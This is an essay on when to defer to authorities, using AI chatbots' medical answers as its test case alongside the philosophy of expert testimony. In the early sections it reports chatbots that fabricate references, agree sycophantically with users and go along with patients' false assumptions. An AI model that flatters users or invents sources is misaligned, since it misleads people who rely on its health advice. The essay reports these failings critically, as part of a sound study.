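# Appeals to Authority and AI Systems: When to Defer to a Source and How Far to Trust Model Outputs

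## What an appeal to authority is and why AI systems raise the question

An appeal to authority, or argument from authority, supports a claim by pointing to a source that asserts it. People get most of their beliefs about medicine or history this way, because nobody has time to check them all firsthand. Writers on logic have disagreed for centuries about whether such arguments are good, and textbooks list them as fallacies about as often as they list them as legitimate reasoning. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have added a new kind of source to the dispute.

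Take a patient on verapamil, a blood-pressure drug, whose doctor has just prescribed Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral pill for Covid-19. The patient asks a chatbot whether the two may be combined. The chatbot answers that they do not interact, and the patient reasons as follows:

1. The chatbot asserts that verapamil and Paxlovid do not interact.
2. What the chatbot asserts about drug interactions is usually true.
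3. So verapamil and Paxlovid probably do not interact.

The patient is imaginary, but ChatGPT did give this answer in a test that Tina Zerilli, who teaches pharmacy practice at Long Island University, presented at a pharmacists' meeting in December 2023 (American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients*). MedCity News (2023) reported that ChatGPT found no interaction between the two drugs, although together they can lower blood pressure dangerously. Nothing in the answer about verapamil would have warned the patient that it was wrong. Only a quarter of ChatGPT's answers in the test were satisfactory. It answered 10 questions wrongly and 12 incompletely, and it did not directly address 11. These results are poor support for the second premise, but they don't show it to be false, because the questions covered drug information in general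 and an incomplete answer may contain nothing untrue.

Even if the second premise is true, the argument is not a deductive proof, in which true premises make a false conclusion impossible, because of the word "usually". Changing it to "always" would make the argument a proof, but the premise would then be false of every known source. The argument can offer only defeasible support, which new information can defeat even while the premises stay true. For example, a leaflet in the Paxlovid box that lists verapamil as a danger would count directly against the conclusion. Discovering that the chatbot had made up its references would take away the reason for believing its answer, but would leave open whether the drugs interact. A pharmacist's word gives defeasible support too.

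The fallacious appeal to authority is traditionally called *ad verecundiam*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* describes the basic mistake as accepting a pronouncement from someone who is not a real authority, or not an authority on the matter at hand. It also includes cases where authorities disagree and the arguer relies on only some of them. The best-known test for telling good appeals from bad ones is the set of six critical questions that the philosopher Douglas Walton drew up for arguments from expert opinion.

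"Authority" can also mean the right to command, which can be confused with epistemic authority. A judge who orders a witness to answer gives the witness a reason to act, whether or not the judge knows anything the witness doesn't. A person has epistemic authority over someone else in a domain when they are much better placed to get the truth about it. A pharmacist has it over most patients on drug interactions, which gives those patients a reason to believe the pharmacist but no duty to obey. A pharmacist can have both kinds of authority, since they may also refuse to fill a prescription. A chatbot cannot order a patient to do anything, so any authority it has must be epistemic, and that depends on how good its answers are in the domain of the question.

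Exchanges like the patient's are now common. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). A June 2026 survey in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found that 22% of US adults use chatbots for information about treatments.

### How a language model comes to state a fact

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers build it in stages, and each stage has a different effect on whether its statements are true.

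Training begins with text prediction. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the word that follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word a little more probable. After enough repetitions, the model continues a sentence about verapamil much as people who write about verapamil would. It learns many facts this way, because predicting pharmacology texts well requires some knowledge of pharmacology. But training rewards matching a false sentence as much as matching a true one. The model also learns little about subjects the text barely covers. Paxlovid, for example, came into use only at the end of 2021. A model whose training text stopped before then would have seen almost nothing about it, but could still produce a knowledgeable-sounding sentence about how it affects other drugs.

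Developers then train the model on feedback. People or other models compare answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. This does much to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions. But it rewards truth only as far as the raters can recognise it. A rater judging answers about a drug without a reference to check may well prefer the clearer answer, or the one that matches what the rater already thought. This step probably contributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what its user asserts. Feedback can be better in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answer and training can reward correctness directly.

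Many AI products add retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the model's input. The model can then base its answer on a source such as a drug label instead of on what it learned in training. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026) asked Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot, about 20 cancer drugs in June 2024. Its 240 answers contained 1,141 citations to 50 websites, and 40% of the citations were to drugs.com and mayoclinic.org. How far a patient should trust Copilot's answers therefore depends partly on how reliable sites like drugs.com are.

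A model may use reliable documents badly. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 230 consumer questions about the painkillers acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen. The correct answer was yes, no, or that the question left out information needed to decide, such as the time of the last dose. Giving the models a sheet of facts from the drug labels raised their accuracy, but it could also make them overlook that information was missing.

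Recent models also reason before answering. They generate intermediate text that works through the problem, then continue from it to the answer. This should help most when a question has several parts to check. Kousar and colleagues describe a failure by GPT-4o-mini, an older model without a long reasoning stage. It approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day after checking only that the total stayed within the 4,000 mg daily maximum, even though each dose was double the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

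### Why fluent wording says little about truth

Fluent technical speech is a fair sign that a person knows the subject. Someone who can explain how one drug slows the breakdown of another has usually studied pharmacology, because there is hardly any other way to learn to talk like that. But fluency is evidence that an answer is true only if it occurs more often with true answers than with false ones. Text prediction trains a model to write like a pharmacologist on every pharmacological question, including those where it has learned nothing useful, so its false answers are written in the same prose as its true ones.

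AI systems can also make up citations. In the 2023 pharmacy study, researchers asked ChatGPT for references with every answer. It supplied them in eight responses, and according to MedCity News, every one was made up. Retrieval has changed this a good deal, since the patient can open a link to a page that exists.

Asking a model the same question again doesn't help much either. Kousar and colleagues put each of their questions to each model five times. The most consistent model, GPT-5.6-terra, repeated its most common verdict 93.6% of the time on average, and that verdict was right on 54.8% of the questions. Answering "no" to everything would have scored 49.6%. Many of its errors were cautious, though. It approved 14.9% of the forbidden doses, while GPT-4o-mini, with almost the same overall accuracy, approved 48.2%. The study included none of the strongest models of late 2026, which may score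 much better. Consistency would still be a poor guide to correctness in any model whose mistakes are systematic, because the model would repeat those mistakes each time it was asked.

Even a signal that a developer designed to help users check answers can be uninformative. In 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot had a double-check feature that marked passages green where a web search found similar content, and orange where it found different content or nothing relevant. Sametinger and colleagues compared the marked passages with specialists' fact sheets where both covered the same point, and found that 99.6% of the green passages and 100% of the orange ones were true.

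The average accuracy of the answers in this study was 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini. The answers were less complete, covering on average 60.2% of the points on the fact sheets for Copilot and 69.3% for Gemini. A patient who believed every sentence would seldom have believed anything false, but could still have missed a precaution because nothing in the text showed what had been left out.

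One known failure is also not enough to predict which way the next will go. ChatGPT missed a dangerous drug pair in 2023. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2025 test of a later model, GPT-5, on the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients. Asked to report only major or contraindicated interactions, GPT-5 flagged an average of 7.2 per patient, compared with 1.1 from the UpToDate interaction checker, a reference tool that many hospitals use. Of GPT-5's 726 alerts, 349 were for pairs for which the checker listed no interaction. The checker is imperfect, and some of the extra warnings may be sound. Still, a patient told by this model that two drugs must not be combined would have had a weaker reason to believe it than the wording suggested.

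### Models as sources and as readers

So far the model has been a source of testimony, meaning a statement taken as a reason to believe its content, and the patient has had to decide what to do with that testimony. Deference, trust and reliance are easy to confuse here. Deference is adopting a source's answer because the source gave it. If a patient follows up the chatbot's explanation, finds the same thing in the leaflet and believes it because it is in the leaflet, the patient has used the chatbot without deferring to it. Trust is the expectation that the source will be right, and reliance is acting on its advice. Someone with a fever at midnight and no open pharmacy may rely on a chatbot while trusting it very little.

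Reliance is appropriate when a person follows advice that is right and rejects advice that is wrong. This is hard to do when the person is asking because they lack the knowledge to tell the two apart. Calibration, the match between a source's stated confidence and how often it is right, would help. Answers that a well-calibrated source gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and a patient can decide that this isn't enough for a heart drug and call the pharmacist. Accuracy alone doesn't help the patient decide when to check, because if a source is right nine times in ten but always sounds certain, its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

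A model also has to give some weight to what other people wrote when it summarises search results or answers a question that assumes the asker's belief is true, and it can give too much. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on 100 patient questions that rest on false assumptions. GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88% of them, but in 73% it supplied the information the patient had asked for, which amounts to going along with the assumption. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%.

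The same model usually both relies on sources and serves as one in a single conversation. For example, a patient may trust a chatbot's answer that is based on a web page, whose author copied a drug label. An error can enter at any of these steps, and the patient normally sees only the chatbot's answer.

### What argument, experiment, audit and case report can show

Philosophers and logicians work by argument, which can establish what follows from what. For example, if true and false answers are worded the same way, it follows that the wording is no evidence of truth, as in the discussion of fluency above. How similar the wording is for a given model and subject has to be measured.

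An experiment changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, so that any difference in the outcome can be traced to that change. Kousar and colleagues could attribute the gain in accuracy to their sheet of drug facts because the same models had answered the same questions without it. In experiments on people, this control makes the situation somewhat artificial. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes one in which participants received made-up medical scenarios, consulted a chatbot, and then identified the right condition only about a third of the time. People who are actually ill might question the chatbot more carefully than these participants did, or less carefully.

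Audits test a product in the form the public uses by asking it a set of questions and marking the answers. The resulting error rate is for that product on those questions at that date, and it depends heavily on how the answers are marked. *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines* (Andrikyan, Sametinger and Kosfeld, 2025) reports that Copilot was 88.7% accurate on 50 common drugs when its answers were compared with a drug-information website. Experts who judged a subset of 20 answers found only about half in line with the scientific consensus. The choice of questions matters as much as the marking. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, *Irish Times*, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". *Confident answers, shaky facts* (epocrates, 2026) appears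 to summarise the same audit, with the same five chatbots and 250 responses, and lists nutrition, stem cell therapies and performance supplements as high-risk areas. A failure rate from topics like those is a poor estimate of how the same chatbots do on questions about two prescription drugs.

*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months and arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre; the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. A case report like this can prove that such harm is possible, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many people asked ChatGPT the same thing and kept eating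 salt. Such evidence also dates quickly. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in 2026, none of them repeated the mistake.

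## Textbook logic: when an argument from expert opinion is reasonable and when it is a fallacy

*Ad verecundiam* means roughly "to modesty". In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke described this kind of argument as a way to win a dispute. One speaker cites somebody eminent, and the other gives in because contradicting such a person would look arrogant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his words, such as "eminency", "dignity" and "breach of modesty", suit social rank better than expertise. Locke ranked these arguments below those from "the foundations of knowledge and probability", but he didn't call them fallacies.

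Shame can silence an opponent whether the eminent person is right or wrong, so the silence is not evidence that the claim is true. Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole had made a similar complaint in *Logic, or the Art of Thinking* (1662). They warned against believing people because of their age, noble birth or attractive manner, which for them included fluency. The warning about fluency also applies to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

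Later writers turned the *ad verecundiam* from a debating tactic into a fallacy, and they focused less on the listener's modesty than on the quality of the source. Jeremy Bentham's *Handbook of Political Fallacies* (1824) gave four conditions, all of which an appeal to authority must meet to be reliable. Bentham had in mind politicians who cited traditional opinion to avoid discussing whether a reform would work.

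By the middle of the twentieth century, students mostly learned about fallacies from a textbook chapter. Irving Copi's influential *Introduction to Logic* (1961) briefly explained eighteen informal fallacies. It put the *ad verecundiam*, or appeal to authority, among the "fallacies of relevance", where the premises have no real bearing on the conclusion. In *Fallacies* (1970), Charles Hamblin called the typical chapter "as debased, worn-out and dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined". Maurice Finocchiaro complained that the textbooks contained very few examples of actual fallacies.

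Lander University's online textbook *Ad Verecundiam (Argument from Authority) Explained with Examples* includes a case that supports Finocchiaro. A popular logic book quoted a line from Galileo in which a speaker asks how anyone can doubt that air has weight when Aristotle says it does. The logic book presented this as a fallacy but left out the next sentence, where the speaker reports Aristotle's evidence that a leather bottle weighs more when inflated.

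### How textbooks separate good appeals from bad ones

More recent textbooks say when an appeal to authority is reasonable, but they differ on the conditions. In the 1998 edition of *Introduction to Logic*, Copi and Carl Cohen write that "we commit no fallacy" when we support a conclusion with an expert's judgment. They add that such a judgment is never conclusive proof, because experts disagree and can be wrong even when they agree. Mizrahi (2013) quotes this passage to dispute it in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*.

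In *Logical Self-Defense*, first published in 1977, Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair say that a good argument needs premises that its audience can accept, that are relevant to the conclusion, and that together give it enough support. They classify bad appeals to authority as cases of "hasty conclusion", where the premises may be relevant but don't support the conclusion strongly enough. They define an authority as someone whose expertise in an area makes their assertions about it more likely to be true than false.

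Lander University defines the fallacy as an appeal to an authority outside that authority's own field. Its standard example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and said that daily vitamin C had delayed his cancer by twenty years. Lander then lists four conditions, any one of which makes an appeal fallacious:

- Most experts in the field don't recognise the authority as an expert.
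- The authority never made the statement.
- The statement falls outside the subject under discussion.
- The authority can't give any grounds for the statement.

An appeal that avoids all four can still lead to a false conclusion. In 1948, *Science News* invited its readers to buy a dish towel that was 20% asbestos. Readers who concluded that the towel was safe were wrong, but Lander doesn't count their reasoning as a fallacy, because the source was suitable but unaware of the danger.

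The three textbooks disagree about experts who can't explain their opinions. Suppose a retired pharmacist is sure that two drugs must not be combined but no longer remembers why. Lander's fourth condition makes it a fallacy to rely on this pharmacist. Copi and Cohen's passage would allow it, and for Johnson and Blair it depends on how often such memories are right. Johnson and Blair have the best answer, because a patient who ignored the warning for lack of an explanation would be ignoring useful evidence, and how useful it is depends on the pharmacist's reliability.

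### Walton's scheme and its six questions

Douglas Walton turned conditions like these into a procedure. Walton (2014), in *On a razor's edge*, gives the basic form of an argument from expert opinion, which he calls its scheme. In plain words it runs:

1. The source is an expert in the field that the claim belongs to.
2. The source asserts the claim.
3. So the claim is true.

Walton's first version, from 1989, concluded only that one may plausibly take the claim to be true. He reads the newer version in the same spirit: people may presume that an expert is right until they have evidence to the contrary. How well the presumption holds up in a particular case depends on the answers to six critical questions:

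- Expertise: how credible is the source as an expert?
- Field: does the claim belong to the field in which the source is an expert?
- Opinion: what exactly did the source say, and does the claim follow from it?
- Trustworthiness: is the source personally reliable, which includes being honest, careful and unbiased?
- Consistency: do other experts say the same?
- Backup evidence: does the source have evidence for the claim?

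When someone asks one of these questions, a listener who accepts both premises doesn't have to accept the conclusion until the question gets an adequate answer. After that, the listener has to accept the conclusion again until someone raises another question. The argument gets stronger with each question answered. Walton doesn't quantify this strength, but Bayesian versions of the questions do.

An unanswered critical question suspends an argument without showing that its conclusion is false. It works like what the philosopher John Pollock called an undercutter, a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. A rebutter is a reason to think the conclusion itself is false. Discovering that a chatbot made up its references is an undercutter, while a leaflet that lists verapamil as a danger is a rebutter.

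In *The Devil is in the Framework*, Makuła (2022) uses an invented dialogue to show how much the answers can matter. Someone argues that Covid-19 vaccines are unsafe because a doctor says so. At worst, the doctor is a paediatrician with little credibility and no evidence who said only that she wasn't sure about children, and other experts disagree with her. At best, she is a respected vaccine specialist who said exactly what was claimed and has evidence for it, and her colleagues agree with her. The argument starts with the same sentence in both cases, so no one can judge its strength from the wording alone.

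If asking a question were always enough to defeat an expert's argument, a stubborn opponent could block any such argument forever. Walton faced this problem in 2001, when the argumentation researcher Chris Reed asked him whether critical questions could appear as statements in a diagram of an argument. Walton couldn't see how, because some questions defeat an argument just by being asked, while others need supporting evidence. He and Thomas Gordon solved this by assigning the burden of proof separately for each question, an approach built into Gordon's Carneades software. If someone asks for the expert's evidence, the argument fails unless that evidence is provided. But anyone who suggests that the expert is unreliable, or that other experts disagree, has to support that claim. In one of Walton's examples, two experts contradict each other and their arguments cancel out. When one of them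 is found to have lied in the past, that expert's argument fails and the other's stands.

Walton's main real-life example is a marble statue of a young man, apparently ancient Greek, that the J. Paul Getty Museum bought in 1985 for seven million dollars. The geologist Stanley Margolis found that the surface had changed chemically in a way he believed took many centuries, and he concluded that no forger could have made the statue. In the 1990s, the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same kind of change in a laboratory. Her result removed Margolis's reason for ruling out a forgery, though it didn't show that the statue was a fake. A letter about the statue's history was also dated 1952 but had a postcode that didn't exist until 1972.

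In Walton's view, whether the experts' support was enough depends on the standard of proof. The case that the statue is genuine might succeed if it only had to outweigh the case against, but it fails the higher standard that Walton thinks appropriate, given how good forgers are. The museum settled on the label "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery". Patients should also set a high standard when a wrong answer could hurt them, so "probably safe" may be good enough for a vitamin but not for a heart drug.

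### How appeals to experts go wrong

The common fallacious forms each get past at least one of Walton's questions:

- Citing someone who is no expert. Lander University has the argument that US policy towards China in the 1980s was mistaken because the actress Shirley MacLaine had grave misgivings about it.
- Citing an expert from the wrong field. Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, points to the physicists in Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's book *Merchants of Doubt*. For years the press quoted them as experts on subjects such as tobacco smoke and climate change, although they had done almost no research on these subjects.
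- Picking one side when experts are divided. In a 1990 survey, 80% of economists agreed that raising the minimum wage causes unemployment among young and low-skilled workers. Citing the whole survey is legitimate. Quoting one economist who disagreed, as if that settled the matter, is not.
- Leaving the experts unnamed. "Experts say this supplement is safe" gives the listener nobody to ask about. Walton considers this one of the most common problems in everyday appeals to experts.
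- Misreporting the opinion. A headline that says "Doctor calls vaccine unsafe" is a misreport if the doctor only said she wasn't sure about children.
- Presenting a biased source as a neutral one. An example would be quoting a factory's own scientists on whether its pollution is legal without mentioning who employs them.
- Treating expert opinion as conclusive. Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, gave an extreme version: believers should hold that the white they see is black if the Church says so.

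A milder version of the last mistake is being surer than the expert. In *Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know*, Botting (2018) argues that an expert's testimony can't justify more confidence in the listener than the expert has. If a pharmacist says two drugs are "probably fine" together, a patient who repeats this as "fine" is claiming more certainty than the pharmacist did.

The shame Locke described still plays a part in the worst appeals to authority. Walton observes that people hesitate to question an expert in a field they don't know, and that a clever arguer can exploit this by making anyone who asks look presumptuous. He recommends that people keep asking questions and accept what experts say only provisionally. In that sense, he says that trusting experts is generally a mistake.

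The opposite error, which logicians call *ad hominem*, is to reject a claim only because of who made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dismissing a woman's proposal for the wetlands because she was once arrested for hunting without a licence, even though her plan could still be very good.

The interest of the factory scientists' employer is a good reason not to take their word that the pollution is legal. It is a poor reason to conclude that their measurements are false, and anyone who has the measurements can check them. Likewise, the fact that a chatbot wrote something doesn't show that it is right or that it is wrong. A patient who assumed that ChatGPT's answer about verapamil and Paxlovid was wrong because a chatbot wrote it would have correctly concluded that the drugs interact, but only by luck, since the same reasoning would have made the patient reject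 every correct answer too.

### Are experts any better than chance?

Walton's method assumes that an expert's word is normally worth something. Copi, Cohen and Daniel Flage's *Essentials of Logic* (2007) goes further and tells students that professors speaking within their fields are right "the overwhelming majority of the time". Mizrahi thinks that such claims are false. He argues as follows:

1. Arguments from expert opinion are weak unless an expert's saying something makes it significantly more likely to be true.
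2. Research on experts shows that it doesn't.
3. So arguments from expert opinion are weak.

Mizrahi uses "weak" to mean fallacious, not just open to defeat by new information. He compares expert opinion to a watch that shows the right time 55% of the time. Nobody would trust such a watch, and according to Mizrahi, expert opinion is little more reliable.

The best-known evidence for the second premise is Philip Tetlock's long study of predictions by academics, economists, policymakers and journalists, who were only slightly more accurate than chance. Mizrahi also cites Robyn Dawes, who found that clinical psychologists got no better results from therapy than non-experts did. In another of his examples, emergency staff at Cook County Hospital were 75% accurate at diagnosing patients who were having a heart attack when they used their own judgment, and 95% accurate when they followed a fixed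 procedure.

Some of this evidence does not support Mizrahi. An accuracy of 75% is worse than the procedure's but much better than a coin toss. He also reports that a physician's diagnosis has a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong enough to cause significant harm, but someone guessing among the many possible diagnoses would do far worse. He sometimes compares experts with chance, sometimes with non-experts and sometimes with procedures. Experts can be less accurate than a procedure, or no more accurate than a well-informed amateur, and still usually be right.

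Mizrahi argues that Walton's critical questions don't rescue the argument. If other experts agree with the claim, we believe it partly because they agree, and if they disagree, their disagreement outweighs one expert's word. He says the same about evidence, and concludes that we don't accept a claim just because an expert says so in either case. Walton replies that Mizrahi has mistaken a stripped-down version of the argument for the whole. For Walton, the fallacy is jumping straight from "an expert says so" to "it is so", and the answers to the critical questions belong in the argument as further premises. This part of the dispute is mostly about what to call an argument once it includes those premises. Neither philosopher thinks people should ignore evidence or disagreement.

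Seidel's best reply is that experts do much more than predict. A historian who tells students when a war began is reporting an established fact, which is much safer than forecasting next year's election. Tetlock's results concern forecasts, so they don't show that professors are wrong about what they teach, which is what the *Essentials of Logic* passage was about. Seidel also argues that fields differ, and that Mizrahi took most of his evidence from politics, economics, psychology and medicine, where outcomes depend on many interacting causes. Mizrahi (2016), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak*, answers that anyone who wants to exempt some fields has to justify the exemption. But Mizrahi's claim is about all experts, so he needs evidence from the other fields too.

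Seidel is less convincing when he appeals to the meaning of "expert". If an expert is by definition someone with unusually many true beliefs about a subject, then people who do no better than chance were never experts. Seidel admits that this move protects expertise from any possible evidence. Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, adds that it makes the argument circular: we should believe experts because experts are the people we should believe. The definition also wouldn't help a patient who has to decide whether to believe someone who appears to be an expert.

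Seidel gave football as an example of a field where experts plainly predict better than a coin toss, although he hadn't looked at any data. Hinton checked the record of Mark Lawrenson, a BBC pundit who predicts football results against a different celebrity guest each week. In the 2014/15 season, Lawrenson won 17 of these contests, lost 17 and drew 4. Hinton reasonably takes this as a warning against trusting experts on reputation, but it doesn't show that Lawrenson would lose to a coin toss, since his guests presumably knew something about football too.

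Seidel's last objection is that Mizrahi undermines himself by relying on studies by experts to show that experts are unreliable. Mizrahi answers that he accepts the studies because they were proper experiments, and that he only has to trust the researchers to follow procedure. This answer is incomplete, since readers usually have only the researchers' word that they followed it. Still, Mizrahi does not contradict himself if his claim is limited, because, as Hinton says, people who are good at running studies can show that other people are bad at forecasting.

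Mizrahi has given up one piece of evidence he cited in 2013, the finding that about two-thirds of the results in top medical journals are later rejected. Seidel objected that this may only show research moving forward. Mizrahi now agrees that the finding doesn't support his premise, though his reason is that published results rest on experiments and not on mere opinion. He has added other evidence, including a study in which clinical neuropsychologists failed to spot adolescents who were faking brain damage. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues that experts are prone to similar cognitive biases as novices. This matters less than it may seem, because two people can share a bias and still differ greatly in how much they know.

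Makuła regards the dispute as purely verbal. On Makuła's reading, Mizrahi counts something as an argument from expert opinion only if nobody knows whether the opinion is true, no evidence supports it, and the expert's peers neither accept nor reject it. These conditions exclude every strong case, so Mizrahi's thesis amounts to the claim that weak arguments from expert opinion are weak.

This is a little hasty, because Mizrahi also describes his target as a case where the expert's word is the only reason to accept the claim, which is common. A patient often has only the pharmacist's word, even though the pharmacist has plenty of evidence. Mizrahi would say that if the pharmacist knows the answer, the case isn't one of opinion, because whatever someone knows must be true. But the patient can't tell whether the pharmacist knows or is guessing. The patient can reasonably think that pharmacists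 usually know this sort of thing, which supports the pharmacist's answer without proving it.

Mizrahi's general thesis therefore fails, but a narrower version holds. Hinton limits it to predictions that go beyond established theory. The neuropsychologists suggest it should also cover some difficult judgments about the present. For claims of this kind, a title and a confident manner are not enough, and the listener should ask how often such experts have been right. Mizrahi is also right that Walton's scheme assumes an expert's judgment is evidence. That assumption needs support from a track record in the field, which is much easier to find for drug interactions, which pharmacists can look up, than for elections.

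### The six questions put to a chatbot

The patient who has read in a chatbot's answer that verapamil and Paxlovid do not interact can use Walton's questions to check that answer, but must do so alone because there is no arguer to take up the burden of proof. A patient at home can answer the questions about opinion and consistency, and can partly answer those about backup evidence and trustworthiness. The patient cannot answer the questions about expertise and field without knowing how the chatbot did in tests.

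The opinion question is the easiest, because the chatbot's words are on the screen. The patient should check whether the answer says that the drugs don't interact or only that the chatbot found no interaction, and whether it is about these two drugs or about verapamil in general. If a relative has passed the answer on from memory, the patient needs to see the original.

Asking the consistency question, whether other sources agree, would have exposed the error. The patient can look for verapamil in the Paxlovid leaflet or call a pharmacist. Asking the same chatbot again isn't enough, because it may repeat its mistake. Asking a second chatbot adds little if both take their answers from the same web page.

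Disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong, and some of GPT-5's extra warnings in the intensive-care test may have been sound. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed tests for choosing between experts who disagree. But a patient doesn't need to know which source is right to act sensibly, since an unexplained disagreement is a good reason to talk to a pharmacist before taking both drugs.

How well the patient can check the backup evidence depends on the product. If the chatbot links to a drug label, the patient can open it and see whether it supports the answer, since even a real page may not cover the combination. Without a link, the patient can ask the chatbot for its evidence, but the reply is more text from the same source and may cite references that don't exist, as ChatGPT's did in the 2023 pharmacy test. Under Walton's rule for this question, an argument fails if someone asks for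 evidence and none is given, so the patient should stop relying on an answer if they can't find the references.

Trustworthiness is harder to apply to a chatbot, because honesty and conscientiousness are qualities of a person. The useful question is whether something other than the facts has biased the answer. The patient can't inspect the model's training or the developer's commercial interests, but does control the wording of the question. "Do verapamil and Paxlovid interact?" is better than "It's fine to take these together, right?", because models tend to agree with their users, and neutral wording removes that source of error, though not the others.

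Walton's burden of proof also needs changing for a general-purpose chatbot. He lets people presume that an expert is personally reliable until a challenger brings contrary evidence. This is sensible for a pharmacist, who has passed exams and can lose their licence. The chatbot has no such licence, so the patient first needs some positive evidence that it is reliable.

For a human expert, the field question is often easy to answer. A patient can tell from a pharmacist's job title roughly which questions to ask and which to take elsewhere. A chatbot will answer questions about heart drugs, tax law and poetry, and knowing that it is good at medical questions in general doesn't help much with a new drug. So for a chatbot, the field question becomes a narrower version of the expertise question, which is how often it is right about interactions between drugs like these.

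The patient can't answer that from the usual signs of expertise. Lander University includes search engines among its kinds of authority, but it defines an authority as a person whose opinion others accept as reliable, and it expects recognition from peers in the same field. A chatbot has no peers in that sense, and popularity with the public doesn't replace their recognition. The patient needs the chatbot's record on similar questions, which can come from a published test of the same version but not from a conversation with it.

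## Philosophical arguments about relying on testimony and experts

Walton's scheme rests on the assumption that an expert's word is evidence. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what makes anyone's word evidence, including that of a stranger giving directions.

### Hume and Reid on believing what people say

In *Of Miracles*, a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume argued that we believe witnesses only because experience has shown us that their reports usually match the facts. On this view, a report is a sign of what happened, as dark clouds are a sign of rain, and without experience nobody could know that either sign was reliable.

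If trust in testimony comes from experience, it should vary with experience. Hume thought we should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in what they say, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently. What they report matters too. He says that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost reasoned correctly, because nothing in a hot country resembled it. A miracle needs far more support than frost does, and Hume's rule is that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

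The main objection is that nobody has enough experience of their own to justify how much they trust testimony. Most people have checked only a tiny share of what others have told them. Hume wrote that no one in any age or country had ever seen a dead man come back to life, but he had personally observed only a small part of one century and knew about the rest from other people's reports. If he counts those reports as part of his experience, he is already relying on the testimony that experience was supposed to justify.

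Goldman (2001) suggests in *Experts* that children may have more evidence than this objection allows. When a parent mentions the cat or the toy under the piano, the child can usually see the object and see that the parent is looking at it. The child could learn from such cases that people mostly talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman doesn't press the point, because a child may already have to assume this to work out what the words mean.

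Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, thought that we are born trusting. In a chapter reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he describes two matching instincts. The "principle of veracity" inclines people to tell the truth, and he says even the greatest liars tell a hundred truths for every lie. The "principle of credulity" inclines people to believe what they hear, and it has no limits in children until they come across deceit. Reid argues that this trust can't come from experience, because experience is only of the past, and a child learning to talk has to expect that people will go on using words in the same way. A promise to do so wouldn't help, since the child would have to trust the promise. Children's behaviour also fits Reid's view better than Hume's, because if trust came from experience, the youngest children should be the most suspicious.

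An instinct can be useful without being a good reason for belief, so Reid's psychology doesn't settle what we are justified in believing. More recently, Tyler Burge and Richard Foley have defended a similar view about justification, that people may believe what they are told unless they have a stronger reason not to. Philosophers call this position non-reductionism and Hume's reductionism, because Hume's reduces trust in testimony to ordinary evidence. Both have drawbacks as practical rules. Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, points out that trusting by default works well only where most speakers are reliable, while demanding positive reasons stops people from learning from reliable speakers they know nothing about.

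The main objection to trusting by default is that it doesn't help when experts contradict each other. Suppose one surgeon recommends an operation and another says it would do harm. The patient can't believe both, and trusting by default gives no reason to prefer either one. As Goldman says, the patient has to find out something about the surgeons.

Reid seems to be right about how trust starts, since a child who waited for evidence before believing anyone would never learn to talk. But the two sides differ much less about experts. An adult choosing a surgeon usually has some evidence about the surgeon, and Burge and Foley agree with Hume that evidence about a speaker can strengthen or defeat a listener's reason to believe.

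### Hardwig's case for depending on experts

With experts, the listener often couldn't check the claim even with all the evidence on the table. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, uses himself as an example. He believes that relativity physics is correct, but he struggled with first-year calculus and can't read the books and articles that support it. He argues that such a belief can still be rational:

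1. People believe far more than they could ever check, because they lack the time and often the ability.
2. If a belief were rational only when the believer had the evidence for it, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and they would become less rational as the society learned more.
3. That is absurd, so it must sometimes be enough to have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons.

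A determined sceptic could accept the conclusion that Hardwig calls absurd, but Hardwig has another argument that doesn't depend on rejecting it. He argues that someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder, less reliable beliefs than someone who listened to experts, so thinking for yourself can be the less rational choice.

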